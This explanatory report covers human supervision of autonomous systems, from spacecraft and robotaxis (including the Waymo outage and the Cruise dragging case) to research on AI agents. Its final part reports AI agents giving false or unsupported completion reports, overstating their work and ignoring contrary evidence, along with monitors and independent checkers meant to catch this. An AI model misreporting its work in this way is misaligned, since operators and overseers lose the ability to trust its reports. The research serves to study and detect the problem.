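The length of a blackout can sometimes show whether a spacecraft is on its expected path. In December 1968, Apollo 8 fired its engine behind the Moon to enter lunar orbit. If the engine had not fired, the spacecraft would have kept more of its speed and come back into view sooner. Its signal returned at the time predicted for a successful burn, so Mission Control had evidence of the burn from a clock and an antenna on Earth before the crew reported anything. Orion fired no engine to enter orbit, but NASA's log for April 6 records that it reappeared at about 7:24 p.m., close to the planned 7:25, so it was on roughly the expected path.

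Perseverance's team also compares plans with results. NASA's map of the December 10 drive shows the actual path, drawn from data received afterwards, over the route that the AI's waypoints implied. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes an animation that adds the paths the rover considered, so that drivers can see why it chose one over another. Both reconstructions rely on the rover's own data, so an orbital photograph of its tracks would be a more independent check on where it went.

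### A spacecraft that receives no commands

Wall (2026), in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*, reports that the company's Autonomy-1 spacecraft is meant to complete its mission after separating from the rocket "without a single command from the ground". AstroForge's Solo system would make the decisions that controllers normally make, but the spacecraft would still send telemetry to Earth. Sputnik 1 also took no commands in 1957, but it had no engine and didn't need to plan a route.

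As of September 23, 2026, Autonomy-1 was still a plan. AstroForge intends to run the software in shadow mode on an earlier spacecraft, DeepSpace-2. ISS Tracker's *AstroForge completes DeepSpace-2 spacecraft* reports that this spacecraft is complete. People will fly DeepSpace-2 while the software computes what it would have done, so engineers can compare its choices with the human operators' without putting the spacecraft at risk.

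Shadow mode can reveal bad decisions at little risk to the spacecraft, but because the spacecraft follows the human commands, the software never has to deal with the results of its own choices. A pointing error of half a degree might be harmless at first but serious after the software has based ten more decisions on it. The number of decisions also limits what engineers can conclude. If the software and the controllers agree 300 times in a row, engineers can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a disagreement rate above about 1 percent, and only for situations like the ones that came up, which may not include serious faults.

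On Autonomy-1, ground controllers could still use every test that needs only telemetry, such as comparing sensors or checking the battery's charge against the log. They could not resend a command, ask for another reading, or switch on a heater to see whether the display responds. Safe mode would also lose much of its purpose because no instructions would come, so the spacecraft would have to recover by itself or tolerate the fault.

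AstroForge's first interplanetary spacecraft, Odin, malfunctioned soon after its launch in 2025, and the company concluded that the solar arrays had not deployed properly, leaving the spacecraft short of power. DeepSpace-2's arrays can supply some power even if they never open, and the spacecraft can do its full mission with only one of the two fully open. This tolerance is more valuable on a spacecraft that nobody can command, because it works even if the software's diagnosis is wrong.

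Outsiders would also need evidence that nobody had intervened. If the spacecraft carries a working command receiver, the claim of "no commands" depends on AstroForge's records. An onboard counter of accepted commands, like the ones in the draft European packet standard, could support the claim if telemetry showed that it stayed at zero from separation to the end of the mission.

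## How many systems can one person supervise?

The number of systems one person can supervise depends on how long each can run safely without attention and how long the person takes to deal with it when it needs attention. Human-robot interaction researchers call this number fan-out. The usual formula gives an upper limit, but supervisors can manage fewer systems in practice because requests for help may arrive together and because people check reliable automation less closely.

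### The fan-out formula

Neglect time is how long a system can safely run unattended, and interaction time is how long a person then spends helping it:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

If a delivery robot can run for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, it needs a person for 1 minute of every 11, so one person can handle 11 robots. If the robots enter a crowded street and their neglect time falls to 2 minutes, one person can handle 3.

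The number of robots one person can supervise also depends on what counts as interaction. Suppose each robot can work unattended for 10 minutes, and the supervisor then needs a minute to understand its situation, a minute to give an instruction and a minute to confirm that the instruction worked. One person can then handle only four robots, because (10 + 3) ÷ 3 = 4.3. Skipping the confirmation would raise the number to six, which gives a company that wants fewer supervisors a reason to skip it.

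In 2008, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell used a simulation to estimate how many drones one person could control. Their estimates fell by up to 67 percent when the researchers counted the time drones spent waiting for the operator's attention. Most of that waiting happened because the operator had lost track of the situation.

The formula is the same as dividing 1 by the share of time each system needs help. In November 2023, Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of the driverless-taxi company Cruise, wrote that its vehicles received remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time. At that rate, the formula gives a limit of 25 to 50 vehicles per person. Cruise said it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 vehicles, which is well below that limit.

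### When many systems need help at once

The formula assumes that each request arrives just as the supervisor finishes with the last. Suppose instead that the 11 delivery robots still run for 10 minutes and need 1 minute of help on average, but both times vary randomly (with an exponential distribution). Queueing theory then gives an average wait of just over 2 minutes before the supervisor gets to a robot. With six robots, the wait falls to about 40 seconds, but the supervisor is idle almost half the time.

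Whether a 2-minute wait matters depends on what the robot does in the meantime. A robot parked at the edge of a sidewalk can wait for an hour, but a car stopped in a traffic lane can't.

A large team can share requests, so if one supervisor is busy, another is probably free. This smooths out random variation in demand, but it doesn't help when a single event causes many systems to need attention at the same time, for the same reason that a common-cause failure defeats two checks.

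For example, suppose 15 remote assistants can each answer one request a minute, and the fleet normally sends 10 requests a minute. A storm then raises this to 30 a minute for 20 minutes. The backlog grows by 15 a minute and reaches 300, so a vehicle that joins the queue then waits 20 minutes. When the storm ends, the team can clear only 5 requests a minute from the backlog, so the queue takes another hour to empty. Average demand over the whole day might still be well below the team's capacity.

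### Waymo's fleet in the San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power failure turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point and describes videos of driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

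Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a vehicle may sometimes request confirmation from a person before it proceeds. The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The outage caused a sharp rise in confirmation requests, and the resulting backlog delayed some answers. The waiting vehicles added to the congestion.

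Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and says they worked well in smaller outages. Waymo's statement doesn't give the number of requests, the number of people answering them or the waiting times, so nobody can calculate the fleet's fan-out from it. The figure of 7,000 crossings doesn't show how many vehicles needed help, or how long they stood still before getting it.

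As a hypothetical example, suppose each vehicle normally needs a minute of help every 4 hours, which gives a fan-out of 241. If the power fails and each vehicle meets a dark traffic signal every 2 minutes, asking for confirmation at one in ten, it needs help every 20 minutes and fan-out falls to 21. The company would need more than 11 times as many people within minutes of the outage.

As the outage continued, Waymo paused its service and told its vehicles to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. Sending one instruction to a whole fleet avoids the limit on how many vehicles one person can command (the fan-out), but operators still need to know that each vehicle has parked in a suitable place. Software can do most of this checking by comparing each vehicle's reported position and speed with the instruction and passing only the exceptions to a person.

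Waymo's main technical change was to send its vehicles information about regional outages so they would cross dark intersections more decisively. The company also said it would revise its emergency procedures and update its training for police and firefighters.

Requiring fewer confirmations will shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check from some crossings. The trade-off depends on how many mistakes the check catches and how serious they are. Suppose a vehicle chooses wrongly at 1 in 1,000 dark signals, and a person would catch half of those mistakes. Checking all 7,000 crossings at 30 seconds each would take about 58 hours of staff time and catch three or four mistakes. The delays probably did more harm than the check prevented if those mistakes would have been minor, but the case for keeping the check is much stronger if one would have been a collision.

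Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineering professor, who thinks regulators should require proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test of remote assistance than the outage because it could damage the mobile network as well as the traffic lights. Better information about power cuts wouldn't help a vehicle facing a blocked road with no link to its supervisors.

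### What people miss when automation is watching

Even a supervisor with enough time may approve the wrong thing. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue despite contrary evidence (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the automation gave no alert (an error of omission). Complacency is a related habit of checking automation less because it is usually right.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes the central experiment, and *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map, and responded when any of four gauges entered a red zone. Each student completed eight trials of about 8 minutes, with 100 such events in all.

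Half of the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The researchers had told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

| Measure | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events that the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
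| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid missed far more of the unannounced events, although the gauges and map showed every one. The experiment shows that people with an aid are poor at catching its mistakes, which is the job a supervisor is there to do. The students with the aid still did better overall because it was right most of the time, so the experiment doesn't show that people are better off without automation.

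On average, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. Telling supervisors that a system is imperfect is therefore unlikely to be enough. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds, though this correlation doesn't show which caused which.

Skitka then tried several remedies with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction didn't change the number of errors, and neither did having a second crew member share the monitoring. Ordering students to verify every instruction didn't help significantly either. Only explaining automation bias had a clear effect. Students who received the explanation followed 2.59 of the 6 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training,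 but they missed just as many unannounced events.

The participants were students working in short sessions with an aid that failed in about one in eight events. Professional supervisors have more training and more at stake. But their systems also fail much less often, which probably makes a failure harder to notice, as it did for the Cambrian line's drivers.

Experienced pilots make similar errors. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated airliner flights in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, yet almost all the pilots shut down the engine. Afterwards, the same pilots said the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

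In a study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, making some pilots more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other cues, and they made fewer errors. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming cues that had not been there. An operator can therefore sincerely but wrongly recall having checked a gauge, so an investigator should compare that recollection with a recording of what the display showed.

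People can follow a wrong cue because they didn't look at the contrary evidence, looked but dismissed it, or looked without taking it in. Putting the evidence next to the recommendation helps mainly with the first problem. For a vehicle at a dark traffic light, the remote assistant could see the camera images and report what the signal shows before the vehicle's interpretation appears. This would take longer than pressing "yes", so each assistant could supervise fewer vehicles.

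### Time on watch and other tasks

Attention also declines during a long watch. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a clock face in small steps and report when it occasionally made a double step. People missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and it happens even when people have no automation to rely on.

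People become more complacent about automation when they have other work to do. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh found that people missed more automation failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. The effect disappeared when monitoring was their only task. Someone who supervises many systems always has another task, so studies of people who watch one machine probably overestimate how many failures that supervisor would catch.

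A supervisor assigned very few systems spends hours watching nothing happen, while one assigned too many faces a queue of requests and has no time for effect checks. A moderate number may work best, but the experiments above don't show what that number is for any real fleet.

### Recent studies of robots, ships and satellites

The most detailed recent experiment, reported in *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), involved one robot. Sixteen people used it to collect and place rocks in a virtual-reality simulation of the Moon while also responding to sounds. In one version, they steered the robot's arm with a joystick. In the other, they looked at a rock or a target area, the system highlighted it, and they pressed a button to confirm before the robot did the rest.

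Supervising was much faster than steering:

| Measure | Joystick | Supervisory control |
|---|---|---|
| Time per rock | 47.65 seconds | 18.43 seconds |
| Workload rating out of 100 | 32.54 | 18.26 |
| Gaze shifts between areas of the scene, per minute | 49.98 | 27.73 |

But the study by He and colleagues found no difference in how quickly or accurately participants responded to the sounds, so the lower workload didn't produce measurably better monitoring. With 16 participants, it could have missed a small improvement. When a rock had to go in a precise spot, participants using the joystick placed it more accurately and succeeded more often.

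The highlighted target works like the read-back of a spacecraft command, because the person sees how the system has interpreted the instruction before anything moves. In this study, however, the simulator had exact data on the identity and position of every rock. Participants didn't have to catch a robot that had misidentified its target, so the experiment provides little evidence about automation bias.

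There is less evidence from ships. MarineLink's *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* describes the experience of Ocean Infinity, which runs uncrewed vessels. Its small onshore team oversees several vessels at once in coastal surveillance work. The company says this is possible only if the data, procedures and decision-making are designed for it, and that recovery plans must be made in advance because nobody can reach the vessel quickly. It doesn't say how many vessels each person handles or how often operators miss something.

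*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a US Air Force research program that aims, among other things, to let a few operators supervise more satellites. Neural networks choose each satellite's movements, and a separate program changes any choice that would break one of 14 safety constraints. The prototype display shows the operator the satellite's state, the movement the network chose and the command the satellite actually received. By comparing the last two, a supervisor could spot a network that often needs correcting before it causes trouble. But Hobbs and colleagues leave studies of operators to future work, so the program has not yet shown how many satellites one person can supervise with this system.

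### The Cruise collision of October 2023

The Waymo vehicles stopped and waited for people. On October 2, 2023, a Cruise vehicle in San Francisco moved when it should have stayed still. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published the firm's report in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering company Exponent.

A car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the driverless Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle braked hard but hit her, and she ended up underneath. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and was programmed to respond to side impacts by pulling over out of traffic. The vehicle therefore drove forward about 20 feet (6 meters) at up to 7.7 miles per hour, dragging her with it. She survived with serious injuries.

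One of the vehicle's cameras showed her legs, but the software didn't classify or track them as a person. The vehicle finally stopped after detecting an unusual difference in wheel movement, which the software treated as a fault. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

Remote staff could not have prevented this. If the vehicle averaged half its top speed, the movement took about 3.5 seconds, which is too little time for a person to receive the images, understand them and send a command, so the vehicle had to do the check itself. Under a safer rule, the vehicle would have stayed still after any collision near a person until the software, or someone looking through the cameras, had accounted for that person. This rule would sometimes leave a vehicle blocking traffic after a minor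 bump and would add to the remote assistants' work.

Staff were also slow to learn what had happened. The vehicle sent the remote assistance center a 14-second video that showed the impact but not the dragging. An employee who watched the whole clip could correctly report that the vehicle had braked and hit a pedestrian without knowing that it had moved again. Employees obtained longer footage in the early hours of the next morning. A display could reduce this risk by showing when a clip begins and ends, and whether the vehicle moved afterwards.

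Cruise's verification failure ended once it had the longer video, but a disclosure failure followed later that day. According to the investigators, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless vehicles. Cruise's representatives intended to rely on the full video to show what had happened. They played it without mentioning the dragging, and problems with the internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly.

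Playing a video to officials doesn't confirm that they received the information in it. Cruise's representatives could have confirmed this by describing what the vehicle did and asking whether everyone had seen it. The company's initial written reports to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, also left out the dragging, and a poor connection can't explain that omission.

In a report that Cruise commissioned, Quinn Emanuel found no proof that the company had set out to deceive regulators. The firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. Cruise later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report.

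Better cameras or more remote assistants might have addressed the verification failure, but they wouldn't have addressed the disclosure failure. A regulator can guard against disclosure failures by getting the vehicle's data directly, so it doesn't have to depend on a company's summary.

### What the rules require for ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has been writing a code for autonomous ships. Its working groups agreed that each ship must have a human master, who may be ashore if the technology allows it but must have the means to intervene.

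In 2025, IMO's safety committee planned to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026 and a mandatory one by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032. Until then, the country where a ship is registered largely determines what its remote operator has to see or record.

### What California requires for driverless vehicles

California's autonomous vehicle rules already bind companies. The California DMV announced their adoption on April 28, 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some provisions took effect immediately, with others to follow later. A background paper by the California State Assembly (2026) calls the rules the most significant update since the state first allowed driverless testing and deployment in 2018. The emergency-response provisions took effect on July 1, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous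 vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes a remote driver, who steers or brakes in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives the vehicle information, advice or a new goal. The DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the staff requirements in that document to vehicles in commercial service.

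The company must describe the data it shares with a remote assistant, such as camera images and vehicle speed, and explain how they help the assistant understand the situation, but the rules don't prescribe what must be on the assistant's screen. The company must also state the average and maximum delay on the link and how it tested that operations remain safe with those delays. It must monitor the vehicle's status and the link continuously, using a redundant communications network.

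The sections on remote staff set no limit on the number of vehicles per person. A company must tell the DMV how it assigns requests and how it decides the number of assistants to have available. This is reasonable, since the number of vehicles one person can supervise varies widely between fleets and streets, but the protection depends on whether the DMV asks what happens when hundreds of vehicles need help at once. The company must also assess the risk of fatigue among remote drivers. The section on remote assistants has no such requirement, although long waits between requests could also affect their attention.

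Remote staff must be able to stop a vehicle in its path and keep it there. The sections on their duties don't require them to confirm that a command worked or, after a collision, to check whether someone is under the vehicle before it moves. A company could include these checks in its own procedures and training.

Since July, companies have had to certify that staff who understand the vehicle's situation will answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also order vehicles out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. The deadline covers only sending the command, so an official who needs a clear street still has to check that the vehicles have gone.

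Companies that test driverless vehicles must report every month any vehicles that became immobilized. Each report must give the location, how long the vehicle stood before a person drove it, what staff did to move it, and whether other vehicles from the same company were stuck within 50 meters. Similar records from the December outage would have shown how long vehicles were stuck and whether they blocked each other. They wouldn't have shown how long each request waited for an answer, which is needed to judge whether a company has enough assistants.

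Vehicles must store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision in a form that nobody can alter, and companies must keep it for three years. That would help investigators understand why a vehicle hit someone. But a recorder that met only this minimum could stop at the impact, as the first video did, and miss what happened afterward, when the Cruise vehicle dragged the pedestrian.

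## How accurate are AI agents' reports of their own work?

AI agents often report success when the work is incomplete or wrong. In tests published in 2026, one model ended 70 percent of its tasks in simulated homes with a false report, and another did so in 25 percent. In a sample of coding agents' reports, 37 percent contained at least one claim that the agents' own records did not support. All this evidence comes from software and simulations, where researchers can look up what happened, so how well it applies to machinery is uncertain.

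### What counts as a false completion report

Suppose an operator asks an agent to stop helium flowing into a propellant tank. The agent closes a valve and reports back. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the evidence supports completion and whether the agent claims it:

| | Agent reports that the flow has stopped | Agent reports that it could not stop the flow |
|---|---|---|
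| Evidence shows that the flow has stopped | Accurate success | Overcautious report |
| Evidence does not show this | False completion report | Honest failure |

A false completion report can lead the operator to take the next step, such as firing an engine, while the tank pressure is still rising, whereas an honestly reported failure delays the operator.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, define the failure this way and call it completion unfaithfulness. Under their definition, an agent that cannot open a required file may use a web page instead if it discloses the substitution. If it presents the result as coming from the file, the report is unfaithful.

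The definition leaves out intent. Earlier researchers called the same behavior "upward deception", but Xu and colleagues avoid the term because a mismatch between actions and a report can't show that the agent meant to mislead. The agent may have misread a result or lost track of an earlier error.

Studies also differ in what they compare the report with. If an agent reports that a valve is closed without checking, and happens to be right, the report matches the valve's actual state, but nothing in the record of the agent's actions supports it.

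### Agents in simulated homes

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 AI models on 1,000 simulated household tasks, such as finding an object or switching on a lamp. At each step, the agent received one picture from its own viewpoint and could move, look around, click on an object or end the task with a report. The agent got no signal of whether an action had worked, so it had to judge from the next picture.

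The report had to include a status such as "success", "fail", "on" or "closed", which a program compared with the simulator's exact record of the room. The researchers scored whether the agent had reached the goal, and separately whether it had both reached the goal and reported this correctly. An agent that fails and admits it gets zero on both scores, so neither one measures honesty. The rate of false reports is more useful for that:

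| Model | Reached the goal | Reached the goal and reported it correctly | Made a false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.7% | 37.8% | 18.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 69.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4 made about three false reports for every success it reported correctly. Its first two scores differ by only 4 percentage points because it reached few goals and almost always reported something, so the small gap is not evidence of reliable reporting. The model dates from May 2025, and newer ones may do better.

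Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues analyzed in detail, 65 to 88 percent of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress, meaning it had neither moved closer to its target nor changed any relevant object. The researchers could not tell whether the models misjudged the situation or simply reported success to end the task.

Some models made the opposite error and failed to report that they had reached the goal. InternVL3.5-38B ran out of steps without reporting anything in 66 percent of its tasks. In 201 of the 399 tasks where it had reached the goal, it kept acting, mostly moving around, until time ran out. A missing report from an agent is therefore weak evidence of failure, as is a missing acknowledgement from a spacecraft.

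In the tasks closest to remote supervision, the agent only had to look at an object and report whether it was on or off, or open or closed. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported the state correctly in 90 percent of these tasks, GPT-5.4 in 72 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 in 46 percent. Guessing between two states would be right about half the time.

The researchers then added a signal after each action to show whether an object was out of reach or the path was blocked, as a robot's own controllers might. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached its goal 14 percentage points more often, and its false reports fell by 9 points. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but its correctly reported successes rose by less than 1 point, and it more often ran out of steps before reporting. Qwen3.6-27B's false reports rose by 4 points, so better information about each action doesn't guarantee a more accurate final report.

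### Reports by coding agents

Coding agents edit files, run commands and then summarize the work for a developer, who may read nothing else. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 500 sessions from a collection of real conversations between developers and agents, and examined the 435 work reports in them. One researcher compared each report with the commands and results that preceded it, and another checked the comparison. They found false or unsupported claims in 162 reports (37 percent), and 100 of those reports contained more than one.

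This percentage is not comparable with the rates from simulated homes, because it includes any unsupported claim about the work, even a wrong count of files. Yang and colleagues present it as a description of their sample, not an estimate for coding agents in general. The sessions came from developers who had chosen to publish their logs, and the records did not always contain enough information to determine whether a claim was true.

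The researchers also examined 339 other claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. About 69 percent overstated what the work had achieved. The rest misdescribed a result, credited it to the wrong thing or gave a faulty technical explanation. This set excludes errors that users never noticed, which may be of a different kind.

In one case, an agent sent a fix to a live service and reported that it was "deployed and healthy". A health check had passed, but its result showed an older version of the software. Later checks found that the old process was still running and the new version had not yet started.

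The same thing could happen after a software upload to a spacecraft, because the old software may keep sending healthy readings if the new version never starts. A health message is better evidence if it includes the version number and the time the software started, which the operator can compare with the upload.

In other cases too, agents had done real work and had real evidence, but the evidence did not support the claim:

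| What the agent reported | What it had | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The task was done | 225 passing tests and a successful upload | The upload went to a different repository from the one the developer was using |
| The code was "all clean" | One line of output showing that a tool had checked 236 files | The line showed that the check had run, not that it had found no errors |
| A plugin should start normally | A 19-millisecond test with a stand-in for the real program | The plugin still hung when the user tried it |
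| There were 14 pending items | Six existing files and four new ones | The total was 10 |

The upload to the wrong repository is like a valid command sent to the wrong valve. The plugin test covered only part of the path to the intended effect, like a relay that reads "on" while the heater stays cold.

Yang and colleagues also built an automated detector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. It splits a report into separate claims and searches the agent's records for evidence of each. In a test on 2,356 claims, it found 87 percent of the unfaithful ones, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers asked the same model directly to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60 percent of them. The more structured method probably helped, although the comparison doesn't isolate which part mattered.

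A detector like this compares the report with the record, so it can't catch errors in the record itself. If a faulty sensor had logged an open valve as closed, the detector would not flag a report that the valve was closed.

### How well agents check their own work

An agent can also test its work before reporting on it. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer. AI judges identified when each agent first had a complete solution and what the agent concluded from its later checks. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that moment on a fresh copy of the system and ran the task's official test. This showed whether the solution was correct when the agent checked it.

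The agents checked their solutions in 99.5 percent of runs, with these average results:

| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Wrong solutions in which the agent found an error | 61% |
| Errors found by agents that were real | 93% |
| Correct solutions that passed the agent's check | 90% |
| Solutions passing the agent's check that were correct | 52% |
| Correctly detected errors that the agent went on to repair | 49% |

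The check passed most correct solutions, but only about half of the solutions it passed were correct, because the agents' first solutions were often wrong. If 31 of 100 first solutions are correct, the check passes 28 of them and about 27 of the 69 wrong ones, so roughly half of the 55 passes are correct. If 80 of the 100 were correct, the same check would pass 72 correct solutions and 8 wrong ones, so 90 percent of the passes would be correct. An operator therefore needs to know how often the agent succeeds at a task before deciding how much to trust a passed check.

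Even so, self-checks are worth having. The agents' accuracy rose by an average of 25 percentage points between their first complete solution and their final one, and every agent gained at least 14. The checks take only a few extra commands, and an agent on a distant spacecraft could run them without waiting for a signal from Earth.

Training can improve both checking and repair. Luo and colleagues had a small model produce a first solution, then had a stronger model take over to check and fix it. Training small models on these demonstrations raised their task completion rates by 10 to 17 percentage points.

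These results suggest that when an agent reports an error in its own work, the error is probably real, so the operator should stop and investigate. If the agent reports that its checks passed, the operator still needs an effect check.

Agents also fail to act on evidence they already have. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For instance, one checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

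An AI model did this labeling, and the researchers had no measure of how well human reviewers would agree with it. The sample included only failed runs, so it leaves out cases in which agents used such evidence to avoid failure.

In one part of the data, 25 of 58 runs ended with a final answer that no agent had written. A content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the software around it printed an answer anyway. Wang and colleagues found this by searching the raw logs, so the finding doesn't depend on the AI labels. A completion report should identify the component that produced it, because a program can print "done" after the agent has crashed.

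### A checker that never sees the agent's account

Self-reports are less risky if an agent can't close a task just by reporting it done. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), an agent's report can only mark an attempt as ready for checking. The work counts as complete only when independently observed evidence confirms it.

Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *StateAct*, tested a checker that works much like this. They are a different team from the one that studied coding reports. Their system does office work on a desktop computer, such as updating spreadsheets and calendars, using the Claude Opus 4.8 model. When the main agent declares that it has finished, a separate checker starts:

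1. The checker receives the user's original instruction, word for word, and access to the machine. It does not receive the agent's messages, plan or reasons for finishing, and it does not know the right answer.
2. It works out where the result should be and looks for it there. A file that the agent created on the side doesn't count as evidence.
3. It reads the saved result directly, for example by listing the entries in a calendar's database. It cannot use the file editor to change anything.
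4. If something is missing or wrong, the checker names the problem and sends the main agent back to fix it. This can happen up to three times.

In one example, the user wanted 14 events in a calendar. A complete copy was in the Downloads folder, but the calendar held only 8. The checker looked in the calendar and rejected the work. If it had relied on the agent's account, it might have accepted the copy.

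The design resembles the nuclear verifier who arrives after the operator has left and finds the valve from the written procedure. However, the checker still passed most of the faulty work:

| Checker's final verdict | Fully correct work | Work with at least one fault |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 28 | 68 |
| Rejected | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 29 | 76 |

The checker passed 68 of the 76 faulty results (89 percent). Of the 96 results it passed, 28 (29 percent) were fully correct, about the same rate as before checking, when 29 of all 105 results (28 percent) were fully correct. A final pass was therefore almost no evidence that the work was right.

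These figures slightly understate the checker's performance. The benchmark's standard for full success is strict, so some of the 68 results were mostly right. The table also leaves out faults that the checker caught in an earlier round and the agent then fixed. The checker sent the agent back in 28 tasks, and 6 of those ended fully correct.

With the checker, the system fully completed 26.9 percent of the 108 tasks, compared with 23.1 percent without it. The difference is four tasks and could be due to chance. Average partial credit rose from 57.5 to 61.6 percent. Yang and colleagues report a larger gain for StateAct, from 20.6 to 26.9 percent, but they are comparing the whole system with the same model working from screenshots, so not all of that gain can be attributed to the checker.

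### Why the checker missed so much

The checker was better at finding missing or misplaced results than wrong values. If an agent misreads an instruction and enters the wrong total in a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet is still in the right place and contains a number, so the checker has to work out the total itself to find the error. It uses the same instruction and documents, and often misreads them the same way.

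Yang and colleagues call this a common-mode failure, another name for a common-cause failure. They traced 38 of the 79 tasks that fell short to reasoning errors, including misread instructions, and 14 to faults in the saved result that the checker should have caught. Most of the others involved ambiguous instructions, or audio, video or live interaction that the model couldn't handle.

Hiding the agent's account from the checker prevents that account from influencing it, but the checker can still reach the same wrong answer on its own. Two checkers built on similar models could share this weakness. Even if their errors were independent, two checkers with this miss rate would both pass about 61 of the 76 faulty results (76 × 0.895²), and the number would be closer to 68 if they shared errors. The experiment doesn't show whether a checker built on a different company's model would have caught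 more.

Engineers can avoid the problem by writing a test for each task that includes the right answer. The StateAct team chose a general checker because writing these tests takes work for every new task. Spacecraft operators already do this work for routine commands when they enter the expected telemetry in a database such as the one in SCOS-2000. If an AI agent switched on a heater, the result could be checked against that telemetry, just as it is for a human controller, without a second model.

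### Monitoring the model's internal activity

A false report may also be detectable before the agent finishes writing it. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. These internal representations can contain information that doesn't appear in the model's answer.

Xu and colleagues' MCAIR system records the numbers from one layer at each step of a task. It combines the first step's numbers, which reflect the original request, with the current step's numbers and an average from the last few steps. A simple statistical formula (logistic regression), trained on earlier runs that people had labeled, turns the combined numbers into a risk score between 0 and 1.

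If the score exceeds 0.5, the system interrupts the agent and prompts it to consider whether the evidence supports the work so far, whether a tool or file has failed, and whether it needs to disclose a substitute source. Before delivering its final report, the agent goes through a similar review and can revise the report.

The researchers tested the method on three small open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They made many of the tasks impossible to complete as instructed, for example by making a required file unreadable. Given one run that ended in a false completion report and one that didn't, the monitor scored the run with the false report higher 91 to 93 percent of the time. The best AI judges, which read the agents' output instead, did so about 83 or 84 percent of the time.

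The interruptions also reduced false completion reports in both models on which the researchers tried them:

| Model | Instructions to the agent | False completion reports without MCAIR | With MCAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | Don't give up easily | 57.9% | 18.4% |
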